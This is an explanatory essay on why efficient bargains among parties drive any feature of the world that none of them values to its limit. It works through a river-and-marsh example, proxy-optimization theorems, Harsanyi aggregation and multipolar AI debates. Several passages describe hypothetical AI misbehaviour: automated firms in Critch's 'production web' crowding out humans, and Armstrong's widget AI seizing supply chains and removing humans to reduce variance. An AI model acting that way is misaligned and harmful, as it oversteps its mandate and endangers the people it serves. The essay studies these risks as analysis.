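# What bargaining leaves unprotected: features of the world that no party values

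## The claim and the hope it answers

When several parties with different aims compromise, each defends what it cares about. No one defends a feature of the world that none of them cares about, so the compromise may use it up completely. This is an old problem in human affairs, and researchers who study advanced AI have taken it up because many people hope that several powerful actors with different values, human or artificial, would restrain one another enough to reach a reasonable outcome. In such a future, the actors' compromises would decide a great deal, including what happens to things that none of them cares about.

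A small example illustrates most of the argument. A river carries 100 units of water a year through a valley, with farmers on one bank and a town on the other. Both want the water, and both are indifferent to the marsh downstream, where herons live. At present each side has a channel that takes 20 units, so 60 reach the marsh. A dam would let them take all the water, but both must agree to build it. They negotiate honestly and agree to build the dam and take 50 units each, and the marsh dries out.

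Neither side got an extreme share. The only extreme result is in the marsh, where nobody at the table was looking.

### Some terms

An *outcome dimension* is a feature of the world that can be higher or lower. The valley has three: water for the fields, water for the town, and water for the marsh. A *party* is an agent whose agreement the compromise needs. A party's *utility* is a number that is higher for outcomes the party wants more, and here it is the amount of water the party receives.

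An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no feasible change would make one party better off without making another worse off. If the farmers and the town each took 45 units and left 10 in the river, the outcome would not be Pareto-optimal, because they could split the last 10 and both gain. A 50–50 split is Pareto-optimal, and so is a 70–30 split. Every Pareto-optimal outcome leaves the marsh dry, because the two parties take all the water.

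More than one split can be Pareto-optimal. The *Nash bargaining solution* selects the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Each side has 20 units without a deal, so a 50–50 split scores 30 × 30 = 900 and a 60–40 split scores 40 × 20 = 800. Leaving 10 units for the herons and splitting the rest equally scores 25 × 25 = 625. Lopsided deals score lower, which is much of the solution's appeal as a model of fair compromise, but it considers fairness only between the parties. If the farmers could already take 40 units on their own, the solution would move to 60–40 in their favour, and the marsh would still get nothing.

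The parties' *coverage* is the set of dimensions that at least one of them values. Water for the marsh falls outside it, so it is an *ignored dimension*. Indifference leads to loss because of the *shared resource limit*, which means that any water left in the marsh could have gone to a field or a tap. Formal papers call outcome dimensions "attributes", and a theorem on omitted attributes generalizes this point.

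### From one optimizer to many

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known statement of the same pattern for a single machine. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables although its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. This happens often rather than always because the system has no reason to change a variable that has no connection to its objective. The trouble starts when pushing a variable to an extreme helps the system achieve slightly more of its objective.

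Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls a closely related problem *edge instantiation*, in which strong optimization tends to pick extreme outcomes that the designers did not intend. *Edge instantiation* gives the example of an AI with the goal of making humans smile, a goal the researcher Bill Hibbard had once suggested. Because the goal specifies the number of smiling faces but not their size, the AI would maximize the number by filling space with molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky argues that this is worse than ambiguity, because an AI that picked at random among all the things that count as smiles might choose something harmless, whereas the highest-scoring option tends to be extreme.

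Giving the AI a more modest goal does not obviously help. Suppose it gets full marks for a cauldron holding at least four buckets of water and nothing extra for a fifth. It can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep pouring, which floods the workshop. One remedy Yudkowsky lists is "full coverage", which means giving the agent a utility function that includes everything people care about, so that no important variable is left free. He thinks this is very hard to achieve.

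The hope is that several agents together might protect a range of values that no single agent would. If one agent cares about safety and ignores freedom, another may care about freedom, and a deal between them will have to respect both. A balance of power should also stop any one agent from remaking the world to suit its own odd goals. The future would then be moderate because it would be a compromise.

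Several writers prefer a world of many powers (*multipolar*) to one with a single dominant power (*unipolar*), for related reasons. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, suggests that multipolar outcomes are likely to be safer for humanity because they are less likely to leave humans disempowered. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that centralized control could permanently lock in values that don't account for, or conflict with, what large parts of the world's population want.

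These are good reasons, but they work by including more values in the bargaining. The same is true of the most developed account of how compromise could rescue the future. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a minority motivated by the good could bargain their way to highly valuable outcomes. Its analogy is a multi-millionaire with a passion for Roman coins that show Julius Caesar, who could acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth because the other collectors would rather have the money. Similarly, if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings and improving it is cheap, the few who do care can pay for a large improvement. Without those few, nobody would make the offer. The paper therefore lists concentration of power among the obstacles to trade, since a small ruling group is less likely to contain anyone with the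 right moral view.

People confuse two hopes about bargaining. The first is that many parties will together value more things than one party does. This is plausible, and the extent to which it holds depends on how much the parties differ. The second is that bargaining makes outcomes moderate in every respect, including those that no party values. The valley is a counterexample to this second hope.

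### Multipolar value fragility

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the second hope most directly. He starts from *value fragility*, the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will by default be quite poor by the other's standards. By "values" he means "values on reflection", roughly what an agent would endorse after thinking matters through.

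The multipolar version adds more optimizers. It involves an agent A and a large set of other agents, whose values all differ at least slightly from A's and from one another's. *Multipolar value fragility* is the claim that if these others intensely optimize the future, it will by default have very little value by A's standards. The claim assumes that no one with power has exactly A's values, so a future that goes well for A because one of the others shares A's values is not a counterexample. Carlsmith thereby sets aside the most common reason for liking pluralism, which is that someone with power may share your values.

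He offers two pictures of how the claim could be true. In the first, agents that can make credible commitments collect all the gains from trade and end up acting like one agent with a merged utility function, so the problems with a single optimizer recur. The valley fits this picture fairly well, because once the farmers and the town have signed, they behave like a single planner whose objective is the product of their two gains. In the second picture, the agents divide the universe and each optimizes its own portion. One fills its part with paperclips, another with staples, and another with thumb-tacks, which is no better than a single optimizer's universe for someone who values none of these things.

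Carlsmith reports that people often feel multipolarity must help, but says he had not found a very strong explanation of why it would. He considers some possible reasons, such as the idea that rivals stop one another from reaching the last, most extreme stage of optimization, and invites readers to suggest better ones.

On its own, one person's failure to find a good argument is weak evidence that there is none, and Carlsmith presents his remarks as loose reflections. He also grants that agents that could act as one might fail to do so in practice, and he thinks the paperclip maximizer is a loaded example. An AI with a slightly flawed concept of honesty is much closer to an honest person than a paperclip maximizer is, and it is unclear how hard anyone would have to optimize before the two diverged.

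The claim about ignored dimensions is narrower than Carlsmith's and easier to test. It does not require that every small difference in values be disastrous. The parties could agree with A about nearly everything, down to the exact weights, and leave out one thing. What it does require is real indifference to that thing on the part of every party, which is a strong condition and often a false one. The argument runs in three steps:

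1. The parties to a bargain protect only their coverage.
2. Pressure falls on everything else, because whatever the parties do not value is available as raw material for what they do.
3. Something important lies in that remainder.

The first two steps are about how bargains work, and a model can show when they hold. The third step is about the world, and it fails if the parties together are unlikely to overlook anything that matters. Whether it holds therefore depends on who the parties are and whether they all overlook the same things.

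### If no party values it, what is lost?

A sceptic could object that if neither the farmers nor the town cares about the marsh, drying it out harmed nobody who was asked, so "loss" seems to be the wrong word. Calling an ignored dimension a *shared blind spot* implies that it matters by some standard other than the parties' present values. There are at least three such standards, and some are easier to defend than others.

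The least controversial standard appeals to *outside parties*, those whom the compromise affects but who have no say in it. These may include fishing families below the marsh with no vote in the valley, grandchildren who would have liked to see a heron, and the herons themselves. The bargain is Pareto-optimal only among those who signed it, so a person can accept every principle of bargaining theory and still think that the fishing families were wronged. AI adds digital servants to the outside parties. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that self-interested people could create such servants with bad lives if doing so benefits the creators. Outsiders' welfare is an ignored dimension only when no party cares about it. Parties often do care, and then it falls within the bargain's coverage.

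A second standard is what the parties themselves would value on reflection. If the marsh cleans the town's drinking water and nobody has noticed, the town already values what the marsh provides and has only made a mistake about the facts. In the harder case, the parties have their facts right but would come to care about the marsh if they thought longer or met someone who loved it. *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought's analysis of how many powerholders would be best for the long-run future, describes this possibility at its largest scale. Perhaps most value systems are concerned mainly with consciousness, while some quite different type of moral good exists that other powerholders would pursue if they knew about it. A powerholder with a rare value system could bring it to their attention, and without one they might never notice its absence.

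Reflection is still an uncertain standard, because people may not accept its authority over them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone choosing a birthday present for a partner. The buyer might strongly suspect that after countless years of earnest ethical thought they would see no justification for favouring the partner over a stranger, but most buyers would get the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would regard their idealized reflective self as undesirably alien. A good argument also cannot always bring people to their reflective view in the time available, which they compare to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest does not value online privacy, but the priest's descendants would arguably lose something if a Sumerian treaty had signed it away for good.

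The third standard is value that does not depend on anyone's caring, now or after reflection. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether such value exists. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made room for it in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (Sen 1979), which criticizes utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism, the view that outcomes settle what is right. His target is *welfarism*, the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on individual utilities. If every individual has exactly the same utility in two valleys, but only one valley has a marsh, a welfarist has to call them equally good. Someone who rejects welfarism does not have to, though rejecting it does not show that marshes have value. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990) defended the opposing position that consequences matter morally, in the end, only through their effects on individual utilities.

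Richard Routley, a New Zealand philosopher who later took the name Sylvan, supplied the most famous case against Ng's side. As The Ethics Centre's *The last man on Earth* tells it, only one human is left alive, and the species will certainly end with him. He spends his remaining time painlessly and efficiently killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. Most people feel that he does something wrong, but traditional ethical theories have trouble explaining what. In the terms used here, the last man case is a bargain with a single party, and it does not cover the rest of life.

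In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley argue that the last man example can't be dismissed by defining "value" as value to humans, because people already understand the words "value" and "moral", and ordinary usage doesn't restrict them in this way. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether anything has value apart from its value to humans. In *The Last Man*, Lamb returns to Routley's original 1973 paper to determine what the example does and does not show. An obvious worry is that the reader who recoils from the last man is alive and quite possibly fond of forests. The recoil may reveal a value that present people hold, in which case any bargain that includes such a reader covers forests, and we learn little from the example about a world without valuers.

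A strict welfarist who agrees with Ng will reject the third standard but must still account for the fishing families and the herons, so the argument does not depend on the last man.

### A failed bargain is a different problem

Sometimes a group destroys something its members value because they could not reach or keep an agreement to save it. From outside, this can look the same as destroying something that none of them valued. An exchange between two AI safety researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, shows how easily people confuse the two.

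*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated firms come to trade mostly with one another. They produce abundant cheap goods, but their boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Humans eventually run out of resources that they need but machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

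That looks like the marsh on a planetary scale. Christiano objected that it could not be if the systems are *aligned*, meaning that they really try to do what their owners want. The owners are shareholders, who need oxygen. Somebody in the story is still securing electricity and new factories, and he argued that an aligned system would put the same effort into securing oxygen. He concluded that the systems must be badly misaligned, because they know they could do far better for their owners and don't try to.

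Critch answered that the story describes a failure to bargain. Each board tells its automated chief executive to skip the meetings that keep it in line with the board's wishes, because the meetings slow the company down. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this. The boards reach deals on simple objectives, such as production, but fail to reach them on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. A third participant doubted that the failure would last, arguing that the great powers are few, can coerce companies, and have leaders who do not want to die, so they have the means and the motive to make the missing deal.

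Christiano and Critch never quite settled whose description was right, but in both of their accounts somebody with power wants the oxygen to stay. In a failed bargain, the outcome is not Pareto-optimal, and every party would sign an enforceable agreement to save the resource if offered one. If the farmers and the townspeople had loved the herons, and had drained the marsh only because each feared the other would drain it first, a good mediator could have saved it. But neither group values the herons. The marsh had its 60 units while the talks were failing, and a good mediator gets the dam built sooner.

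A failed bargain and an ignored dimension need different remedies. Critch distinguishes two kinds of intervention: giving all the agents suitably strong preferences against human marginalization and extinction, and reducing competitive pressure while building more cooperative ways for the agents to interact. More cooperation can fix a failed bargain, but it does not protect a dimension that no agent values. Changing the agents' preferences can help with that problem by making them value more features of the world, provided someone knows which features to add.

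A failure to agree can also lead to a situation in which no party values what needs protecting. In Critch's story, the machines' true objectives are opaque parameters tuned for productive business practice. By the end, humans cannot stop the companies from operating and are no longer parties to the bargaining. Because the boards failed to agree, control of the oxygen has passed to agents that have no use for it, and they may not protect it however well they bargain with one another.

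## Proof that an efficient bargain sacrifices what no party values

The valley example has two parties and three dimensions. A general proof has to cover any number of parties and any way of dividing the gains between them. Most of that proof already exists for the simpler case of one machine with an incomplete goal.

### A robot with an incomplete goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants a robot to improve the world but cannot write down everything that would count as an improvement. The world has *L* attributes (the paper's term for outcome dimensions), and a state *s* is a list of *L* numbers, one per attribute. The person's utility *U*(*s*) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.

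The robot receives a *proxy* instead of *U*. The proxy is a simpler function *P* that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. It is also continuous and rises with each attribute it includes. The remaining attributes are *omitted*.

The robot faces two limits. Under the shared resource limit, a state *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the cost function *C* is continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute *i* also has a lower bound *b*ᵢ.

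Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran this example, overall utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly while the proxy kept improving. They tried all six pairs of attributes as the proxy, and each pair eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

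### Why omitted attributes end at their lower bounds

Their Theorem 1 explains the pattern. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, spells out the proof, which goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose the robot has settled on a state that maximizes the proxy, and some omitted attribute *k* is still above *b*ₖ.
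2. Lower *k* by a small amount ε that keeps it above its bound. The proxy does not depend on *k*, so the robot's score stays the same. The cost falls, because *C* rises and falls with every attribute.
3. The resource limit now has some slack. Because *C* is continuous, the robot can raise an attribute *j* that the proxy does include by some small amount δ and stay within the limit.
4. The new state is feasible and has a higher score, so the original state did not maximize the proxy.

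Russell wrote that unconstrained variables will "often" go to extreme values. In this model they always do, because the cost function makes every attribute compete with every other.

The proof assumes little about the person. Neth points out that the proxy has to rise with its attributes, but *U* does not. The theorem describes where optimization ends, but without further assumptions about the robot's path, we can't tell how soon the omitted attributes will decline.

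### From one robot to many parties

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Neth comes closer to bargaining by treating the attributes as agents who negotiate over fixed resources, so that a proxy is the deal that only some of them would reach. In the version below, the negotiators are instead parties with preferences over attributes. This extension of the proof appears in neither paper.

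Suppose any number of parties take the robot's place, with the same cost function and lower bounds. Let *k* be an attribute that no party's utility depends on. Suppose also that at least one party always wants more of another attribute *j*, and no party wants less of it. Then *k* is at its lower bound in every Pareto-optimal outcome.

If *k* is above its bound, the parties can lower it a little without making any party worse off. This frees some of the resource, which they can use to raise *j*. At least one party then gains and none loses, so the original outcome was not Pareto-optimal.

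For example, suppose an advertiser who values only revenue and a publisher who values only engagement are jointly in charge of the website. Each of the four attributes starts at 5, for a total of 20, and has a lower bound of 0. Since 4 × 5² = 100, the starting point already uses the whole budget.

Suppose the two have drafted a deal that puts revenue and engagement at 7 each and leaves diversity and well-being at 1 each. This is feasible because 49 + 49 + 1 + 1 = 100. Cutting diversity from 1 to 0 frees one unit of the budget, so revenue can rise from 7 to √50, or about 7.07. Cutting well-being to 0 does the same for engagement. Revenue and engagement then total about 14.14.

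Cutting diversity from 5 to 4 frees 9 units of the budget and raises the advertiser's revenue from 5 to 5.83, while cutting the last unit of diversity raises revenue by only 0.07. Each cut adds less revenue than the one before, but neither party has a reason to stop, because neither loses anything when diversity falls. Someone who valued all four attributes equally would have refused even the first cut.

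The proof does not depend on how the parties divide their gains, so it holds for any bargaining rule that always selects a Pareto-optimal outcome. The Nash bargaining solution is such a rule because it maximises the product of the parties' gains, and a change that helps one party and hurts none raises that product. In this example, it gives each party 7.07, a gain of 2.07 over the starting point. A rule that favoured the advertiser might put revenue at 8 and engagement at 6, which also uses the whole budget (64 + 36 = 100). A fairer rule changes revenue and engagement but leaves diversity and well-being at 0.

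The condition that no party objects to the increase in *j* matters. If the farmers want a taller dam and the town wants a lower one, using spare concrete to raise the dam would make the town worse off. But the two sides could still sell the concrete and share the money. An ignored attribute is spared only if every use of the resources freed by sacrificing it that helps one party would hurt another.

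### What each additional party changes

We now add a regulator who values only diversity, and then a users' association that values only community well-being. The results below assume that the parties share equally.

| Parties | Each valued attribute | Ignored attributes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | three at 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.07 | two at 0 | 14.14 |
| 3 | 5.77 | one at 0 | 17.32 |
| 4 | 5 | none | 20 |

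With *c* valued attributes, each ends at 10/√*c* and the total is 10√*c*. These values depend on the number of attributes valued, not the number of parties, so ten more advertisers would still leave diversity and well-being at 0.

The advertiser and the publisher each lose 1.30 when the regulator joins, so they have a motive to keep it out. When the users' association joins too, they lose the rest of their gains. With all four parties bargaining, there is no deal to make, because the starting point already uses the whole budget and one party can gain only if another loses. The two-party deal's gains came entirely from the attributes it ignored, diversity and well-being. If those had stayed at 5, they would have used half the budget, and revenue and engagement would have stayed at 5 as well.

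One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. They show that a robot can then safely pursue a suitably chosen proxy, but add that holding a large and unknown set of attributes fixed is hard to arrange. In the website example, the same rule would also prevent the advertiser and the publisher from making any deal.

A proxy that includes every attribute people care about can still fail to protect what they value if it trades those attributes off at different rates than people do. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. If people value some state on this frontier at η or less, then there is a proxy that rises with every attribute but brings human value down to η or below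 under strong enough optimization. The converse also holds. In one of their examples, a restaurant's AI agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

On the website, the state with revenue at 10 and the other three attributes at 0 is on the frontier, though its total is only 10. By the theorem of Cross and colleagues, some objective that rises with all four attributes would lead there. The four parties avoid this result because each can refuse any deal that leaves its attribute below 5. A veto therefore protects an attribute better than being included in someone else's objective. Cross and colleagues show only that such bad proxies exist, and do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

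### Harsanyi's theorem and Pareto indifference

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi reached a closely related result about how an impartial planner should combine the preferences of everyone in a society. He assumed that the planner and the individuals all follow expected utility theory, meaning each values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He connected the planner's preferences to the individuals' with one condition, *Pareto indifference*. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) defines this to mean that if every individual is indifferent between two gambles, the planner is too.

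The conclusion, in the form given by Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, is that the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

Pareto indifference alone allows some weights to be negative. Mongin shows that stronger Pareto conditions make all the weights non-negative or strictly positive, in a version of the result that covers many possible sets of individual preferences at once.

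If the advertiser and the publisher are the only individuals, the planner's utility is *a*₁ × revenue + *a*₂ × engagement + *b*, so diversity and well-being have zero weight. This also follows directly from Pareto indifference. Both individuals are indifferent between websites with (7, 7, 1, 1) and (7, 7, 0, 0), so the planner must be too.

It is less obvious why the planner must add utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain this with an example. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and a coconut is the worst fruit for both. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get their preferred fruit or both get coconuts. In the second, it decides which of them gets their preferred fruit and which gets a coconut. Both gambles give each person an even chance of their preferred fruit or a coconut, so each is indifferent between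 them, and by Pareto indifference the planner is too. If the outcome where both get coconuts has a value of zero, half the value of pleasing both must equal half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. Doubling each side shows that the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each alone.

The same step excludes equality, which many people value. Someone might prefer the first gamble because Ann and Bob share the same fate, whereas the second is sure to leave them unequal. But if neither Ann nor Bob cares about equality, the planner can't either, so equality is an ignored dimension, like diversity on the website.

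Harsanyi intended this kind of exclusion. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote his view that moral evaluation should not appeal to "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". His original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, but later writers have proved the result in various ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that even if Pareto indifference holds only approximately, the planner's utility is still approximately a weighted sum.

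As in the valley, a zero weight leads to a loss only because of the shared resource limit. Harsanyi's planner considers the preferences of everyone in society, whereas a bargain reflects only the preferences of those who must agree to it. A planner who included the website's users would give weight to whatever they cared about, but the advertiser and the publisher can make a deal that gives those things no weight.

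*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an AI system that acts for several people, called principals. If the system can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. On the website, equal weights give the 7.07 split, and weights of 4 to 3 give the split of 8 and 6. The parties can bargain over the weights, but every sum they could agree on omits diversity because none of them values it.

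Critch and Russell also show that Harsanyi's fixed weights fail when the principals hold different beliefs. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that a cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green, though neither cares about its colour. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. If they agree that whoever is right gets the whole cake, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split. In general, the efficient policy shifts weight over time towards the principal whose beliefs better predict what the system observes. The colour now determines who gets the cake, but the policy still serves only Alice's and Bob's utilities, and their disagreement about the colour does not make either of them value it.

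A mediator who cared about diversity could try to add it. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, restate a theorem about the consequences. If a planner's evaluation depends on anything besides individuals' utilities, and meets a continuity condition for a single good, then the planner must sometimes rank one state above another that every individual strictly prefers. On the website, a mediator who added up all four attributes would prefer the draft deal (total 16) to the final one (total 14.14), even though both parties strictly prefer the final one.

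The general proof starts with two states that all individuals find equally good but the planner does not. Adding a tiny amount of something everyone likes to the state the planner ranks lower makes everyone prefer that state, but by continuity the planner still ranks it lower. Critics of the theorem, whom Kaplow and Shavell answer, accept it for a single society with one set of preferences and dispute only what it implies across different societies. Their objection does not affect a bargain, which has one set of parties with one set of preferences. Anyone who wants to protect a feature that no party values must change what the parties value, bring in a new party, or sometimes overrule the parties' unanimous choice.

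### Ignored harms rise to their maximum

So far every attribute has been a good that the parties use up, but the same proof covers harms. Suppose the town in the valley can release up to 10 tonnes of waste a day into the river, and neither side minds. Define cleanliness as 10 minus the tonnes released. Treating waste takes money that could go to fields or taps, so cleanliness competes for a shared resource like any other attribute. Since no party values it, every Pareto-optimal deal sets it to 0, and the town releases all 10 tonnes.

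The proof assumes that preventing the harm takes more resources than causing it. When inflicting a harm takes more than avoiding it, the same reasoning shows that the parties reduce it to zero. Neither the farmers nor the town would pay to poison the herons, because poison costs money and dead herons are worth nothing to them. Indifferent parties therefore cause harm only as a by-product, and cruelty that takes extra resources occurs only if some party wants it. The bad lives of the digital servants that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe could be such a by-product, if treating the servants decently took any of their owners' resources.

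### How large the loss can be

The harm from driving an attribute to its lower bound depends on how low that bound is. On the website the bound is 0, and no efficient deal between the advertiser and the publisher can bring the total below 10. But community well-being could plausibly fall far below zero if harassment and fraud take over. Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell states when low bounds make the loss arbitrarily large.

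Squares no longer work as a cost function here, because a negative number has a positive square and cutting an attribute below zero would use up the budget. A cost function that Neth uses in a smaller example avoids this. Let an attribute at level *s* cost 2^*s*, and let the four costs sum to at most 128. Level 5 costs 32, so the starting point again uses the whole budget, and the total is still 20. With two parties who share equally, the outcome depends on the lower bound of the two ignored attributes:

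| Lower bound | Each valued attribute | Total of all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.98 | 11.95 |
| −5 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| −20 | 6.00 | −28.00 |
| −100 | 6.00 | −188.00 |

As the bound drops from 0 to −100, each party gains about 0.02 and the total falls by 200. Lowering the bound further can make the losses arbitrarily large, while the parties' gains stay limited.

The theorem needs two definitions. A set of states is *compact* if it includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Optimization is *u-costly* if pushing the proxy to its highest possible value eventually leaves the person's utility at *u* or below. Theorem 2 then states that these two conditions are equivalent:

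- For every number *u*, the set {*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*} is compact.
- For every number *u*, every proxy *P* that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a threshold *B* such that optimization is *u*-costly whenever *b*ₖ < *B*.

The first condition means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The example satisfies this condition because the budget keeps every attribute at 7 or below, and if the total must be at least *u*, no attribute can be lower than *u* − 21.

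The proof that the first condition implies the second starts with any utility level *u*, however low. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least *u* to the person. If the lower bound allows it, the robot can raise that score further by slightly reducing the omitted attribute to increase one in the proxy. The feasible state with the highest proxy score overall must therefore be worth less than *u*. Since this argument works for every *u*, a low enough bound makes the result arbitrarily bad for the person.

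The theorem extends to bargains in the same way as Theorem 1, though again this step is not in the paper. The weighted sum of the parties' utilities replaces the proxy, as long as it rises with every attribute they value. *U* becomes the utility of an outside observer who cares about all the attributes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a single agent by measuring how much information its goal contains. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the goal causes catastrophe, although the same goal can be useful to an agent with suitably limited capabilities.

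Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. The condition also fails in the valley for an observer who counts every unit of water equally. For that observer, the total is 100 both before and after the dam, and it would remain 100 however much water the parties took from the marsh. Theorem 1 still holds, since the marsh dries out, but this observer sees no loss.

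Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition that separates the two kinds of case. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from raising it slightly, divided by the resources this takes, or (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ)/(∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ). Suppose that utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and that the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive minimum. Compactness then holds if each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute rises, and eventually approaches zero. An observer for whom each extra unit of water matters less than the one before, whether it goes to a field, a tap or the marsh, can meet this condition. To such an observer, the last water taken from the marsh would be worth far more there than in fields that already have plenty. The observer's loss from draining the marsh is still limited, because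 the marsh cannot hold less than no water.

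## When an ignored dimension survives

The proof that the marsh ends up empty depends on more than the parties' indifference, and each of the other conditions can fail. The water must be usable elsewhere. The parties must be able to drain it without disturbing anything they want, and they must agree on some use for it. They must also reach the end of the optimization, because the proof describes only that end point.

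### Things not worth taking

In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the cost function rises with every attribute, so cutting any attribute frees part of the budget. But destroying many features of the world would free nothing the parties want. Suppose a cliff above the river has ancient carvings on it. They use no water, so neither the farmers nor the town would gain by destroying them, and they survive even if no one defends them. Part of the marsh could survive for a similar reason. If pumping out the last 10 units of water costs more than they are worth, an efficient deal leaves them in the marsh.

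This protection weakens as the parties become more capable. Better pumps make the last 10 units worth taking, and a taller dam needs stone, which the parties quarry from the cliff. The protection also doesn't prevent accidental damage. If blasting for the dam would crack the carvings, indifferent parties will not pay even a little to blast elsewhere.

The parties may instead need the marsh for something, but this protects only as much of it as they need, and only until a substitute costs less. Suppose the town knows that the marsh filters its drinking water, that 15 units are enough for this, and that clean water is worth giving up those units. An efficient deal then leaves 15 units in the marsh, well below the present 60. If a treatment plant could do the same job for the price of 10 units, the parties would build the plant and take all the water.

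An ignored dimension can also survive because it rises and falls with something valued. If the town keeps a stretch of river full for boating, and that stretch drains into the marsh, the herons get water whenever the boats do. How long this lasts depends on what links the two. Neth points out that correlations are fragile, and that two features that used to rise and fall together may stop doing so once somebody optimizes for one of them. Theorem 1 explains why. Suppose a person cares only about *x* but asks for *y*, because the two have always risen together. If they compete for resources, the states with the most *y* have the least *x*, and optimizing *y* leads to those states. In the valley, somebody will eventually notice that a gate below the boating stretch could send the water to the fields instead of the marsh.

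The proof also doesn't determine what happens to the marsh when the parties' wishes are so opposed that every use of the freed resources helps one side and hurts the other, as in the dispute over the dam's height. The marsh is still unprotected in that case. If the two sides stop talking and fight, each will use whatever helps it win, including clay from the marsh for embankments.

### Modest goals and early stopping

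The proof assumes that at least one party always wants more. If instead the farmers and the town each want only 30 units a year, neither has a reason to take the remaining 40, which stay in the marsh.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explains in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* why modest goals may still be dangerous. He imagines a widget-making AI that can build widgets the conventional way, build them more efficiently, invent new methods, dominate the world's widget industry, or take over the world and optimize everything for widgets. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible, or a limited but very large number, gains from the last option. An AI that wants exactly 15 widgets seems to have no reason to go beyond conventional production.

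However, production varies by chance. If the AI loses (*w* − 15)² points for making *w* widgets, its expected score is

−(variance of *w*) − (average of *w* − 15)²

Ordinary methods can bring the average to 15, which makes the second term zero, but reducing the variance takes control over whatever causes it. If output averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2, the expected loss is 4 points. If the AI could cut the standard deviation to 0.5 by taking over its suppliers, the loss would fall to 0.25 with no change in the average. Armstrong suggests that such an AI might build excess capacity, seize its supply chains and remove any humans who could get in the way.

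The same thing can happen in the valley, where the farmers and the town each want their 30 units every year but the river may carry only 50 in a drought. A reservoir could cover the shortfall, but filling it in wet years would take water that now reaches the marsh. A town that can accept running short one year in twenty needs a much smaller reservoir than one that wants a guarantee. Modest goals therefore protect the marsh best when the parties also accept some risk of missing them.

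Parties might also stop short of the best option they can find. Cross and colleagues see promise in AI designs such as *quantilizers*, which choose from the top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best one. Suppose the farmers and the town consider all the ways to divide 100 units of water among the fields, the town and the marsh. They rank these by the total the two of them get, and pick at random from the top tenth. The marsh then gets 2.5 units on average. If they pick from the top half, it gets 13.8. A random choice is unlikely to leave the marsh with nothing, but even fairly mild selection gives most of the water to the farmers and the town.

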